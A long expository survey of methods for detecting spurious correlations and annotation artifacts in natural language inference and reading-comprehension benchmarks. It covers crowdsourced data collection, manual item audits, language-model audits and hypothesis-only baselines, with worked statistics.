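# Methods for detecting spurious correlations in reading-comprehension and natural language inference benchmarks

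## The two tasks, their benchmarks and what makes a correlation spurious

Natural language inference (NLI) and reading comprehension are two standard tests of how well a program handles the meaning of written text. In NLI, the program receives two sentences and decides whether the first supports the second. In reading comprehension, it receives a passage and a question and has to find the answer. Researchers score programs on benchmarks, which are large collections of such items with known answers, and have often treated a high score on a well-known benchmark as evidence of language understanding. However, many benchmarks contain spurious correlations, which are patterns that let a program find the right answer without understanding the text, or after seeing only part of it. Research on detecting them grew quickly from 2018 on.

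### Natural language inference

An NLI item consists of a premise, a hypothesis and one of three labels. The label is entailment if a reader who accepts the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true, contradiction if they would conclude that it is false, and neutral if they could conclude neither. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) explained the task to their hypothesis writers with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field". The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, because dogs are animals and a field is outdoors. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the premise gives neither the dogs' age nor their reason for running. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because the dogs cannot run and sit at the same time.

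Natural language inference was earlier called recognising textual entailment (RTE), and many authors use the two names interchangeably. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) points out that "entailment" is looser here than in logic, where the hypothesis must be true in every situation in which the premise is true. Annotators for the first RTE challenge, a competition for entailment systems, were instructed to accept very probable inferences even if they were not certain.

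The couch example also relies on the convention that both sentences describe the same dogs at the same moment. Without it, the sentences don't contradict each other. Bowman and colleagues illustrate the problem with one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, and are neutral if they describe two different ones. Bowman and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by having the premise and hypothesis in each pair describe the same photographed scene.

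### Reading comprehension

Reading-comprehension benchmarks differ in the form of the answer. In some, the program marks a span of words in the passage. In others, it chooses from a list of options or writes its own answer. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), introduced by Rajpurkar et al. (2016), uses spans. One of its passages describes precipitation as water vapour that condenses and "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". To answer it, a reader has to find the right sentence and see that "under" introduces a cause there, not a location.

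### How crowd workers wrote the data

Earlier RTE datasets had fewer than a thousand examples each, too few to train a neural network. For the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), Bowman and colleagues recruited about 2,500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The dog example comes from their instructions. This produced 570,152 pairs, spread almost evenly over the three labels because every premise came with one hypothesis of each kind. For about a tenth of the pairs, four other workers also chose a label, and a label with at least three of the five votes became the official one. About 2% of these pairs had no majority.

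Photo captions describe a narrow range of situations, so *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) repeated the procedure with premises from ten genres of American English, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction. For the resulting corpus, MultiNLI, 387 workers wrote the hypotheses for 433,000 pairs. The training data covers only five of the genres. The test data has a "matched" part from those five and a "mismatched" part from the other five, so that researchers can test how well a model handles unfamiliar kinds of text.

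For SQuAD, workers read a paragraph from Wikipedia, had about four minutes to write up to five questions about it, and highlighted the shortest answer to each in the text. This produced 107,785 questions on 536 articles. Workers could see the answer sentence while writing the question, and the designers evidently expected copying, since they disabled copy and paste on the paragraph and reminded workers above every paragraph to use their own words.

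### Why writing to order leaves patterns

For SNLI and MultiNLI, workers were given a premise and a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit. They were paid by the piece and had to invent a new sentence each time. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) argue in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that this led workers to rely on a few quick strategies. They could contradict a premise by using "no" or "nobody", or by saying that the people in the photo were asleep, which conflicts with almost any activity a caption might mention. They could write a neutral hypothesis by adding a purpose or a flattering adjective, and an entailed one by replacing a specific word with a general one or leaving something out. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words that appear in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses.

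Workers may have learned some of these recipes from the instructions. The example in the instructions has "animals" and "outdoors" in the entailed sentence and a purpose clause ("to catch a stick") in the neutral one, and all of these became typical of the same labels in the finished corpus. Gururangan and colleagues inferred the recipes from the finished text, without watching anyone write. Bowman and colleagues give some direct evidence, as they caught a few workers reusing one sentence for many premises and had to warn workers against it.

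Two later datasets suggest that hurried, low-paid workers are not the only cause of these patterns. In *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, Herlihy and Rudinger (2021) examined 14,049 pairs with premises from intensive-care patients' records and hypotheses written by a small team of physicians. The physicians also relied on formulas. When asked for a false statement about a very sick patient, they often described the patient as well, with phrases such as "normal heart rhythm". When asked for a statement that might be true, they tended to supply a likely cause, such as a drug overdose for a patient with an altered mental state. Of the pairs that fitted the "everything is fine" pattern, 83.8% had the contradiction label, compared with a third if the labels were evenly spread.

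Text written by language models shows similar patterns. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the SNLI instructions, almost unchanged, to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, three models from 2023. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the 133,629 training pairs written by GPT-4, which used it to contradict all kinds of captions. The word "outdoors", which comes from the example in the instructions, strongly indicates entailment in the output of all three models. Newer models may well write more varied sentences, but the procedure would still give them the label before they write.

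### Why a random test set hides the problem

The usual way to test a trained model is to set aside part of the dataset before training and score the model on that part. If the choice is random, the test examples come from the same source as the training examples and have the same habits in them. Take some invented numbers. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, the hypothesis contains the word "no" in 1,000 of them, and 800 of those 1,000 are contradictions. A random tenth of the data will then contain about 100 hypotheses with "no", of which about 80 are contradictions. In symbols,

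P(contradiction | "no") ≈ 0.8 in the training set and in the test set alike.

A model that has learned only to answer "contradiction" when one of these sentences contains *no* gets about 80 of the 100 right, while random guessing among the three labels would get about 33. Its score can't be distinguished from that of a model that gets 80 right by reasoning.

To keep models from benefiting from memorised premises or passages, SNLI and MultiNLI confine each caption or premise to one part of the data, and SQuAD splits its articles at random into 80% for training and 10% each for development and testing. These splits do not remove patterns in how people write hypotheses. Even MultiNLI's mismatched test set changes only the source of the premises, and the hypotheses still come from the same procedure. Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier without any premises, and it was right on 53.9%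 of the matched test set and 52.3% of the mismatched one, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most frequent label, so most of what it had learned from the hypotheses carried over to the new genres.

Some of the habits belong to individual writers, and a random split puts the same writers in both the training and test sets. To measure the effect, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on a dataset without certain writers' examples, tested it on those examples, and compared the result with a random split of the same size. In OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions in which one person had written 24% of the examples, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points for every held-out group of five writers. In MultiNLI it fell by at most about 5 points and sometimes rose. Moving a few of a held-out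 writer's examples into the training set quickly raised accuracy on OpenBookQA but hardly changed it on MultiNLI. Personal style therefore explains little of what is wrong with MultiNLI. The habits that matter there are probably the ones most writers share, which splitting the data by writer cannot remove.

All of this assumes a model trained on the benchmark's own training set, as nearly every model in the early literature was. A current language model that answers from a prompt alone has not learned the patterns specific to SNLI, unless SNLI was in its pretraining data. It can still have its own biases toward certain answers.

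### What makes a correlation spurious

Models learn correlations from data, and most of these are useful. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *A survey of methods for revealing and overcoming weaknesses*, call a correlation between input and expected answer spurious if it has no causal basis in the underlying task and is only an artefact of a particular dataset. Their example is the word "no", which occurs more often with contradiction than with entailment in SNLI and MultiNLI. The meaning of "no" does not make a sentence pair contradictory, since "No cats are in the room" entails "No cats are under the bed" (given that the bed is in the room). The survey places the word in the premise, whereas Gururangan and colleagues counted words in hypotheses, but the cat example applies to both because "no" appears in both sentences. Similarly, in one popular reading-comprehension dataset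 of numerical questions, the most frequent answer to questions that begin with "How many" is "2".

A cue is a feature that is spuriously correlated with the label or answer, such as the word "no" or the words "How many" in these examples. Many papers call it an artifact. A shortcut is a way of answering that a model has learned and that relies on cues.

An item that contains a cue is usually valid. "There are animals outdoors" follows from the sentence about the dogs, and a model should know that dogs are animals. Gururangan and colleagues stress that the problem lies in the sample as a whole, which contains too many entailments of this kind. Checking items for wrong answers therefore won't reveal spurious correlations, and deleting every item with a cue would also delete legitimate inferences.

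The definition leaves room for disagreement about what belongs to "the task". In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other, as when both depend on a third. That sense does not fit SNLI very well, because the assigned label causes the choice of words. For example, a worker told to write a contradiction might use the word "nobody". Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 machine-learning papers to see what researchers mean by "spurious", and found only 12 that used a causal sense. The most common objection was that the correlation fails to hold on new data (126 papers). Others were that it is irrelevant to the task (104), that it does harm (80) and that a person would not use it (53). A paper could count under several of these.

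A correlation can be spurious in one sense but not another. A link between "outdoors" and entailment would still hold on new data from workers given the same instructions, but it would be irrelevant to whether one sentence follows from another. Bell and Wang add that researchers who appeal to new data seldom specify which data they mean. The survey's definition is based mainly on relevance, which suits benchmarks meant to test understanding but requires someone to judge what the task is. Under a stricter view, which is still disputed, any single word that predicts the label by itself is a spurious cue.

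### The cue, its use and the missing ability

Research on spurious correlations involves three separate questions: whether a dataset contains a cue, whether a given model uses it, and whether that model lacks the ability the benchmark is meant to test. Finding a cue answers only the first, so it does not show that models with high scores on the benchmark cannot reason.

Examining the data alone can establish that a cue exists, but showing that a model uses it requires testing that model. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, showed that the presence of a cue can be a poor guide to whether a model uses it. They took SNLI items whose label a simple model could guess, mostly from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her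 ox in a desert". The original premise put the girl in a green field, which made the hypothesis a contradiction, and the new premise put her in the Sahara, which made it an entailment. A model that relies on the hypothesis would give the same answer for both premises.

RoBERTa, a 2019 language model trained on ordinary SNLI data, mostly did not. For five of the six possible changes of label, it gave the new correct answer in 76% to 90% of cases. The exception was the change from neutral to entailment, at 42%, so the paper's summary that accuracy was consistently above 70% is too generous. Still, the model used the premise most of the time, even though its training data was full of cues. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the idea to more tasks and datasets and found that some models do rely on part of the input, depending on the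 task and the data, so use of a cue has to be checked case by case.

It is even harder to tell whether a model is able to reason. Srikanth and Rudinger imagine a person who learns a task from examples that contain giveaways. Without the premises, the person can learn only the giveaways, but with the full examples they may also learn to do the task properly. A model could likewise use a cue when one is available and reason when there is none. Using the premise does not prove that a model reasons well, and Srikanth and Rudinger claim only that it is a necessary condition.

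A model's failure also needs interpreting. *Beyond Leaderboards*, the first version of the survey by Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), distinguishes a trained model from its architecture, the general design of the network. If a model fails because of its training data, the same architecture might succeed after training on better data.

### A taxonomy of methods

The 2022 survey sorts the methods into three families: those that investigate data, those that investigate models and those that improve models. It covers 121 papers on English-language data, up from 69 in the first version. Of the 121 papers, 57 deal with NLI and 50 with reading comprehension. Its search began with four influential papers and followed citations in both directions until October 2020. The table gives the question that each kind of method is meant to answer.

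| Family | Kind of method | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating data | Manual analysis | What does a reader need to know or do to answer these items, and are the official answers right? |
| Investigating data | Partial-input baselines | Can a model find the answer without part of the input? |
| Investigating data | Ablation of words, word order or reasoning steps | Can a model find the answer when the input, or its own design, rules out a certain skill? |
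| Investigating data | Heuristics and correlations | Which features of the input predict the answer, and how many items do they affect? |
| Investigating models | Challenge sets, also called stress tests | Can the model handle one particular phenomenon, such as negation? |
| Investigating models | Adversarial evaluation | Does the model fail on inputs designed to defeat it, while people still answer correctly? |
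| Improving models | Adding or removing training data | Does different training data make the model more reliable on unfamiliar examples? |
| Improving models | Changing the architecture or the training procedure | Can a model learn the task properly from data that still contains cues? |

Methods in the data family can directly show only whether a cue exists. Tests of models can show whether a model uses the cue, and they also provide evidence about the model's ability, although Schlegel and colleagues warn that a special test set usually differs from the training data in more ways than the intended one. An improvement method can support a diagnosis if the model changes in the way the diagnosis predicts, but it does not detect spurious correlations by itself.

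Only 4 of the 18 methods in the survey that look for correlations between input and answer concern reading comprehension, compared with 7 of the 9 manual analyses. Schlegel and colleagues attribute this to the form of the answers. An NLI label means the same thing in every item, so researchers can count which words occur with it. A SQuAD answer is a stretch of text in a paragraph, and its position numbers have no meaning to correlate with a word.

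The survey also found no report of a quantitative test for spurious correlations for 46 of the 96 datasets it investigated (45 of 95 by the count elsewhere in the same paper). When the survey appeared, there were no published figures to show whether those datasets contained cues.

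## Reading examples and errors by hand

### How a manual analysis works

A direct way to find out what a benchmark tests is to read some of its items and note what each one requires. Researchers usually start with a random sample of 30 to 100 items. They write a coding scheme, which is a list of categories such as "one sentence of the passage paraphrases the question" or "the official answer is wrong", each with a definition and examples. One annotator categorizes every item in the sample, and ideally a second annotator codes some of the same items independently. The researchers then measure how well the two agree, and compare the categories with a model's right and wrong answers. They can also read only the model's errors, as Naik and colleagues did before building their 2018 stress tests for NLI, or code the reasoning that a language model writes out.

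The percentage of items on which two annotators agree can be misleading if one category is very common. Suppose each annotator calls 90% of items sound, but picks them at random. They will still agree on 82% of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. In this example, an observed agreement of 91% would give a kappa of only 0.5.

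Small samples also limit precision. If 25 of 100 items fall into a category, the usual approximation for a 95% interval is

0.25 ± 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 100) ≈ 0.25 ± 0.085,

and an exact calculation gives roughly 17 to 35%. For a category with 2 items in 100, the exact interval runs from 0.2 to 7%. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many items. These intervals cover only the luck of the draw. If the annotators misjudge items, a larger sample will not help.

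### Missing names in news stories

*A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (Chen, Bolton and Manning, 2016) is an influential early example. It examines a dataset built automatically from news articles and their bullet-point summaries. Each question is a bullet point with one name missing, and the program has to choose the missing name from those in the article. To stop programs from answering from general knowledge, the dataset's creators replaced all names with numbered markers, using software to work out which expressions referred to the same person or thing.

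Chen and colleagues read 100 random items from the CNN part and assigned each to the first category that fit from a list of six. They then checked how two of their own systems, a classifier with hand-designed features and a neural network, did on the same items.

| What the item requires | Items | Classifier right | Network right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the words next to the gap | 13 | 13 | 13 |
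| Recognising a paraphrase in a single sentence | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| Using a partial clue, such as a few shared words | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Not answerable, because the software confused the names | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous, or too hard for the human readers | 17 | 2 | 1 |

Only 2 of the 100 items required reading more than one sentence, although the dataset was meant to test the understanding of whole articles. Another 25 were faulty, ambiguous or too hard for people. Chen and colleagues concluded that accuracy much above 75% was unlikely and that their network, at 73.6% on the CNN test set, was close to the limit. The sample supports this only loosely, because the confidence interval for the share of bad items is 17 to 35%. The limit could therefore be anywhere from 65 to 83%, and lucky guesses would raise it a little. The paper also doesn't report how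 often annotators agreed, which matters most for the "ambiguous or too hard" category, since another reader might have solved some of those items.

The classifier provides separate evidence that the task was easier than it looked. For each candidate name, the classifier used features such as how often and how early the name occurs in the article, and whether the words beside it match the words beside the gap. It reached 67.9% accuracy on the CNN test set, compared with 63.8% for the dataset makers' best neural network. On the development set, its accuracy fell from 67.1% to 60.5% without the neighbouring-word feature, and to 63.7% without the frequency feature. Matching neighbouring words is at least a crude form of reading, but the frequency of a name is a spurious cue because it has nothing to do with what the bullet point states.

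The neural network did better than the classifier mainly on paraphrases, where it had to recognise that different words meant the same thing, so these findings don't show that it merely matched words.

### Which skills the questions need

In 2017, Saku Sugawara and co-authors defined ten "prerequisite skills" for answering reading-comprehension questions and used them to label questions from SQuAD and from MCTest, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories for children. *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) reproduces some of their figures. Keeping track of a list was required for 5.0% of the SQuAD questions and 11.7% of the MCTest questions, and arithmetic for none of the SQuAD questions and 4.2% of the MCTest questions. According to the survey, definitions of such skills are subjective and change from one study to the next.

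A year later, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, examined whether easy questions need different skills from hard ones. They first automatically sorted the questions in 12 datasets into easy and hard. A question counted as hard if a neural network scored zero on it when given only its first two words, and the answer was not in the passage sentence that shared the most words with the question. The rest counted as easy. For example, one easy SQuAD question asks when hackers got into Sony Pictures' e-mail system. The passage contains only one date, so the word "when" is enough to find the answer.

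The researchers then labelled 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each dataset, 720 in all, without knowing which group a question came from. In SQuAD, 13 of the 22 valid easy questions needed only word matching, compared with 5 of the 23 valid hard ones. Background knowledge was needed for 5 of the easy questions and 11 of the hard ones. Sugawara and colleagues report that both differences had the same direction in 10 of the 12 datasets, but some of the differences were tiny. In NarrativeQA, a dataset about film scripts and books, word matching was enough for 13 of 28 easy questions and 13 of 30 hard ones. That gap has the same direction as the one in SQuAD but is too small to be evidence of a real difference.

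The labels also show that some hard questions are faulty. In ARC-Easy, which pairs science exam questions with textbook passages, 9 of the 30 hard questions had no answer in their passage, compared with 1 of the 30 easy ones. In SQuAD, 4 hard questions and 1 easy question were ambiguous. The network's F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, was 45 on SQuAD's hard questions and 77 on the whole set. The loss of shortcuts does not explain the entire drop, because some of these hard questions have no single right answer.

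### Wrong and debatable answers

Schlegel, Valentino and colleagues (2020) made the most detailed check of official answers in reading comprehension in *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards*. They coded 50 random items from each of six benchmarks for the required reasoning and knowledge, the linguistic features, and whether the official answer was correct. The first author coded all 300 items, and the second author also coded a fifth of them. Scoring one annotator's labels against the other's gave an F1 of 0.82, which means that both annotators chose about 70% of the labels that either assigned. Unlike kappa, F1 does not correct for chance agreement.

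| Benchmark | Wrong answers (of 50) | Debatable answers (of 50) | Answer stated directly in the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 6 | 17 | 26 of 30 answerable items |
| HotpotQA | 1 | 12 | 13 of 50 |
| ReCoRD | 0 | 4 | 31 of 50 |
| MultiRC | 5 | 14 | 30 of 50 |
| NewsQA | 5 | 16 | 38 of 38 answerable items |
| DROP | 0 | 5 | 9 of 50 |

In total, 17 of the 300 answers were wrong and 68 were debatable. The count of debatable answers comes from the paper's detailed table, which gives a higher share for HotpotQA than the running text does. One MS MARCO-style question is how long to cook six pounds of pork. The official answer is that the passage doesn't contain this information, but the passage gives 25 minutes per pound. Another question is where a person was killed, and the official answer is "Arkansas", although the passage also names the county.

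In a benchmark with many such answers, a model that reads well and answers "150 minutes" or names the county loses marks. A researcher who looks only at the scores might conclude that it cannot do arithmetic or find a location. If annotators tend to choose the less precise answer, a model can also learn this tendency from the training data and score well for a reason unrelated to comprehension.

Schlegel and colleagues also looked for small words that change the meaning of a sentence, such as "not", "almost" or "if". They suggest that such words would distinguish systems that understand a passage from those that only match words, since a passage could mention both "a 42 yard TD" and a 50-yard touchdown that a player *almost* scored. Only five of the 300 items depended on negation, and none on a conditional. This is fairly strong evidence that such items are rare across the six benchmarks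 as a group, but weaker evidence for any single benchmark, because a feature that is absent from 50 items can still occur in up to 7% of the dataset.

Some shortcuts are visible in a single example. One HotpotQA question asks for the 2010 population of the city 2.1 miles southwest of Marietta Air Force Station. Only one sentence in all ten passages mentions a population in 2010, so a reader can skip what looks like a necessary first step, identifying the city from another passage.

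### When annotators disagree

An NLI item's official label can be unrepresentative of people's judgments without being wrong. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) studied five NLI datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI. According to *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020), their study found items on which people inherently disagree, even though the datasets report high agreement overall. They argue that a single majority-vote label hides this uncertainty.

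*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) sorts ten sources of disagreement between annotators into three classes: uncertainty about what the sentences mean, gaps in the guidelines, and annotator behaviour. In the first class, people may differ on whether "technological advances" include advances in electronics. Whether two sentences about a sinking boat describe the same boat would fall in the second class, since the guidelines can settle it with a rule. More training for annotators might reduce careless labelling, but it would not make a vague phrase more precise.

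Disagreement among annotators can look like a weakness of models. *MERGE* (2025) tested several NLI models on SNLI and MultiNLI and found 30 items that all of them got wrong, 66% of which had high variation in their human labels. In one, a man and a woman sign copies of books, and the hypothesis is that two people sign copies of their latest novel. Three of five annotators chose "entailment", presumably because people usually sign books they have written. But the premise doesn't say that the book is a novel or their latest, so "neutral" is at least as defensible. A researcher who saw only the official label might suspect that the models had learned to associate extra detail with "neutral", which is a real cue in SNLI, but the error alone doesn't show whether the models relied on that cue or the label is questionable.

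Weber-Genzel and colleagues created VariErr NLI in 2024 to separate annotation mistakes from real disagreement. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes the design. Four annotators labelled each of 500 MultiNLI items and explained their choices in writing. Two months later, the same annotators judged every label-explanation pair without knowing who had written it. If an annotator rejects their own earlier explanation, the first label was probably a mistake. If the annotator still accepts it and others do too, the item may have more than one reasonable label. This method takes far more work than a majority vote, and four annotators give only a rough estimate of how opinion divides. *EVADE* (2025) uses language models to generate and validate explanations to find errors in NLI labels.

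### Audits by language models

Recent audits cover far more items, partly because language models do some or all of the reading. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove label errors and ambiguity. They found that leading models still failed on some simple tasks, including school-level math word problems. Errors in a benchmark can hide such failures. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model will score about 95%, so the real mistakes of another model with the same score may go unexamined.

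How items are chosen for an audit affects what the audit can show. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a revised test of question answering over long documents, drew its corrections from questions where one system's confident answer disagreed with the official one. This is an efficient way to find errors, but it leaves the error rate of the whole test unknown. It may also favour the system used for the search, because that system's score on those questions could only rise.

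*From Small to Large* (2026) uses a more careful design, though for medical questions. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the official answers to 612 questions: 445 on which four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve tested models got wrong, and 60 drawn at random from those that all twelve got right. The auditor wasn't shown which group a question came from or how the models had answered, and it chose its own answer before judging the official one. A second reviewer, told to defend the official answers, rejected only 11 of the auditor's 136 complaints. Leaving out the remaining 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points but hardly changed their ranking. In 94 of the questions that no model solved, at least eight models gave the same "wrong" answer, and the reviewer let the complaint stand in 59 of these. But language models may share misconceptions, so this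 is not independent proof that the official answers are bad. The flagged questions have been released so that clinicians can check them.

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, offer a general tool for auditing multiple-choice questions. It looks for three kinds of flaw:

- **Contamination:** a web search finds the question with its answer online, so models may have seen it in training.
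- **Shortcuts:** models choose the right option without seeing the question, and cannot reconstruct the question from the options either.
- **Writing errors:** the item breaks one of 19 rules that teachers use for exam questions, such as having a single best answer, plausible wrong options and clear wording.

The condition about reconstructing the question reduced the share of items with a suspected shortcut from 83% to 6% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

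To validate the tool, Balepur and colleagues compared language models' judgements with 8,042 human judgements. Of these, 4,123 came from an existing study of student exams, and the rest were new labels for NLP benchmarks. A second person also labelled part of the new data and agreed with the first at least 84% of the time for each kind of flaw.

| Flaw | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
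| Contamination | 71% | 0.44 |
| Shortcuts | 82% | 0.61 |
| Writing errors, NLP benchmarks | 82% | 0.53 |
| Writing errors, student exams | 86% | 0.33 |

The last row shows why kappa is needed. Writing errors were so rare in the student exams that a judge who never reported any would have agreed with people 93% of the time. On the NLP benchmarks, the tool is clearly better than chance but makes many mistakes on individual items, so it is better suited to comparing datasets than to deciding whether to remove a particular question. Its developers advise against using it without human review.

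Balepur and colleagues then applied the tool to up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. None of these is a standard NLI or passage-reading test, so the figures do not apply directly to those tests. The tool found 47% of TruthfulQA questions online and shortcuts in about a fifth of the questions from SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations. Every item checked from HellaSwag, where models choose the most plausible continuation of a text, broke at least two writing rules. Some of the rules concern style, so breaking one does not always make an item invalid.

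Writing errors seemed to affect scores more than shortcuts did. Ten models averaged 75% on items with at least two writing errors and 83% on the others, and excluding the flawed items moved some models by up to two places in the ranking. Items with shortcuts were no easier on average than the rest, and excluding them did not change the ranking. This fits the earlier finding that a model may ignore a cue when it has the full input, although items with shortcuts may also be harder in other ways.

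The audit also covered revised benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a well-known collection of exam questions with additional wrong options written by language models. According to BenchMarker, the share of questions with more than one correct option rose from 10% in the original to 22% in MMLU-Pro. For example, one question about how much an atomic number changes has "zero" as the official answer and counts "does not change" as wrong. Accuracy is lower on MMLU-Pro than on the original, but part of the difference evidently comes from questions like this one.

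### What reading one item at a time misses

Reading examples by hand can reveal a wrong answer, an ambiguous sentence or a passage with only one date in it. It is poorly suited to finding cues that are patterns across many items, because each item, such as "There are animals outdoors", can be sound on its own.

A typical sample is also too small to make such a pattern noticeable. If a cue occurs in 1% of hypotheses and 80% of those are contradictions, as in the invented example of the word "no", a sample of 100 items will contain about one hypothesis with the cue. The chance of seeing five or more is only about 0.4%, and even five would not stand out unless the annotator already suspected the word. A language model that checks 100,000 items one by one against a rubric would also miss the pattern, because it never compares the items. A program trained on the hypotheses alone can detect it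 by comparing them, so nobody has to guess which word to look for.

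## Training a model on part of the input

A partial-input baseline is a model trained and tested with part of every item removed. In NLI, researchers usually remove the premise. Nobody can tell from the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" alone whether it follows from the missing premise. If a model predicts the labels of such hypotheses much better than chance, their wording must carry information about the label.

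### The procedure

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the method in four steps, to which the comparison at the end of the last one is a natural addition:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep, such as the hypothesis.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part, and leave the labels as they are.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the shortened training examples.
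4. Score it on the shortened test examples, and compare the result with the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most frequent label.

The third step is easy to skip by giving hypotheses without premises to a finished NLI model. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* points out that such a model was not trained on inputs of this kind, so its answers may only reflect how it behaves on unfamiliar material.

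The logic of the test fits in one formula. If h stands for the hypothesis and y for the label, the best accuracy that any model can reach from the hypothesis alone is

A = Σ P(h) × max P(y | h),

where the sum runs over all hypotheses and the maximum over the labels. A is never below the majority-class baseline, and it is higher only if the most likely label depends on the hypothesis. For example, suppose that the three labels are equally common and that a tenth of all hypotheses contain a word that goes with "contradiction" 80% of the time. If there is no other cue, A is about 40%, compared with a baseline of 33%.

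A classifier trained only on the hypotheses can't beat the highest accuracy possible from them, except by luck with the test sample, and it may do much worse. Its score is therefore a lower bound on how well the hypotheses alone can predict the labels. A score clearly above the baseline shows that the hypotheses contain a cue, but a classifier can also score at the baseline because it failed to find a cue that exists.

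### Ten NLI datasets

The widest early application is by Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. They took InferSent, a neural network that had done well on SNLI, removed the half that processes the premise, and trained the rest on ten datasets. In two of these, SNLI and MultiNLI, people had written the hypotheses on request. In five, people had only judged sentences that software had paired or generated. The other three were "recast", meaning that researchers had automatically converted data from another language task into NLI pairs.

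| Dataset | Origin | Hypothesis only | Majority class | Best published result, full input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | written to order | 69.0% | 34.3% | 89.3% |
| MultiNLI, matched | written to order | 55.5% | 35.5% | 80.6% |
| SPR | recast | 86.6% | 65.4% | 80.6% |
| SciTail | judged | 66.6% | 60.0% | 77.3% |
| JOCI | judged | 62.6% | 57.3% | none |
| FN+ | recast | 61.1% | 57.5% | 80.5% |
| ADD-1 | judged | 85.3% | 85.3% | 92.2% |
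| SICK | judged | 56.9% | 56.9% | 84.6% |
| MPE | judged | 42.4% | 42.4% | 56.3% |
| DPR | recast | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.5% |

(The first two MultiNLI figures come from the development set, because the test labels were not public.)

On SNLI, the network got twice as many items right as the majority-class baseline without reading the premises. It beat the baseline by 20 points on MultiNLI, and among the other datasets only SPR showed a similar gain. This fits the explanation that people leave cues when they write hypotheses to match an assigned label, although Poliak and colleagues saw no clear trend by type of dataset.

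SPR is the dataset where the baseline beat the best published system, by six points. Its hypotheses state properties of the participants in an event, for example that someone was sentient or was aware of what happened. The network correctly accepted that "Experts" were sentient and rejected the same statement about "The campaign". It failed on expressions such as "Some" or "Each side", whose meaning depends on the premise. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different sort of bias from relying on a word like "nobody", because knowing that experts are sentient is real knowledge about the world. But a model can use that knowledge without inferring anything from the premise, so a score of 80% on SPR is poor evidence of inference.

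In FN+, the cue was whether the hypothesis was grammatical. The dataset pairs sentences with copies in which a single word has been replaced, and records whether the meaning survived. Some replacements produced broken sentences, such as "That is the way the system creations", and these were more common among the non-entailments. Poliak and colleagues checked the grammar of 200 hypotheses by hand, 50 for each combination of official label and prediction. Among the true entailments, 88% of those that the network recognised were grammatical, compared with 68% of those it missed. Among the non-entailments, 38% of those it mistook for entailments were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it rejected. Even among hypotheses with the same official label, the network's predictions followed the grammar to some degree.

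On the four datasets without any gain, the network gave every item the most frequent label. These are also the four smallest of the ten, with between 3,400 and 10,000 pairs, while the others have at least 25,000. Their hypotheses may contain no cues, or a neural network may need more examples to learn one. For DPR, the best published system with full input did no better than the baseline either, so the result doesn't show whether the dataset is clean or was too hard or too small for the models of the time.

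### Easy and hard test items

Gururangan and colleagues published the same test on SNLI and MultiNLI in the same month, with a simpler classifier, fastText, which uses only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a text. It reached 67.0% on SNLI, two points less than the neural network of Poliak and colleagues, and the 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI mentioned earlier. Most of what a network of that period could learn from the hypotheses was therefore at the level of words and short phrases. Both papers also list these words, which is a separate detection method.

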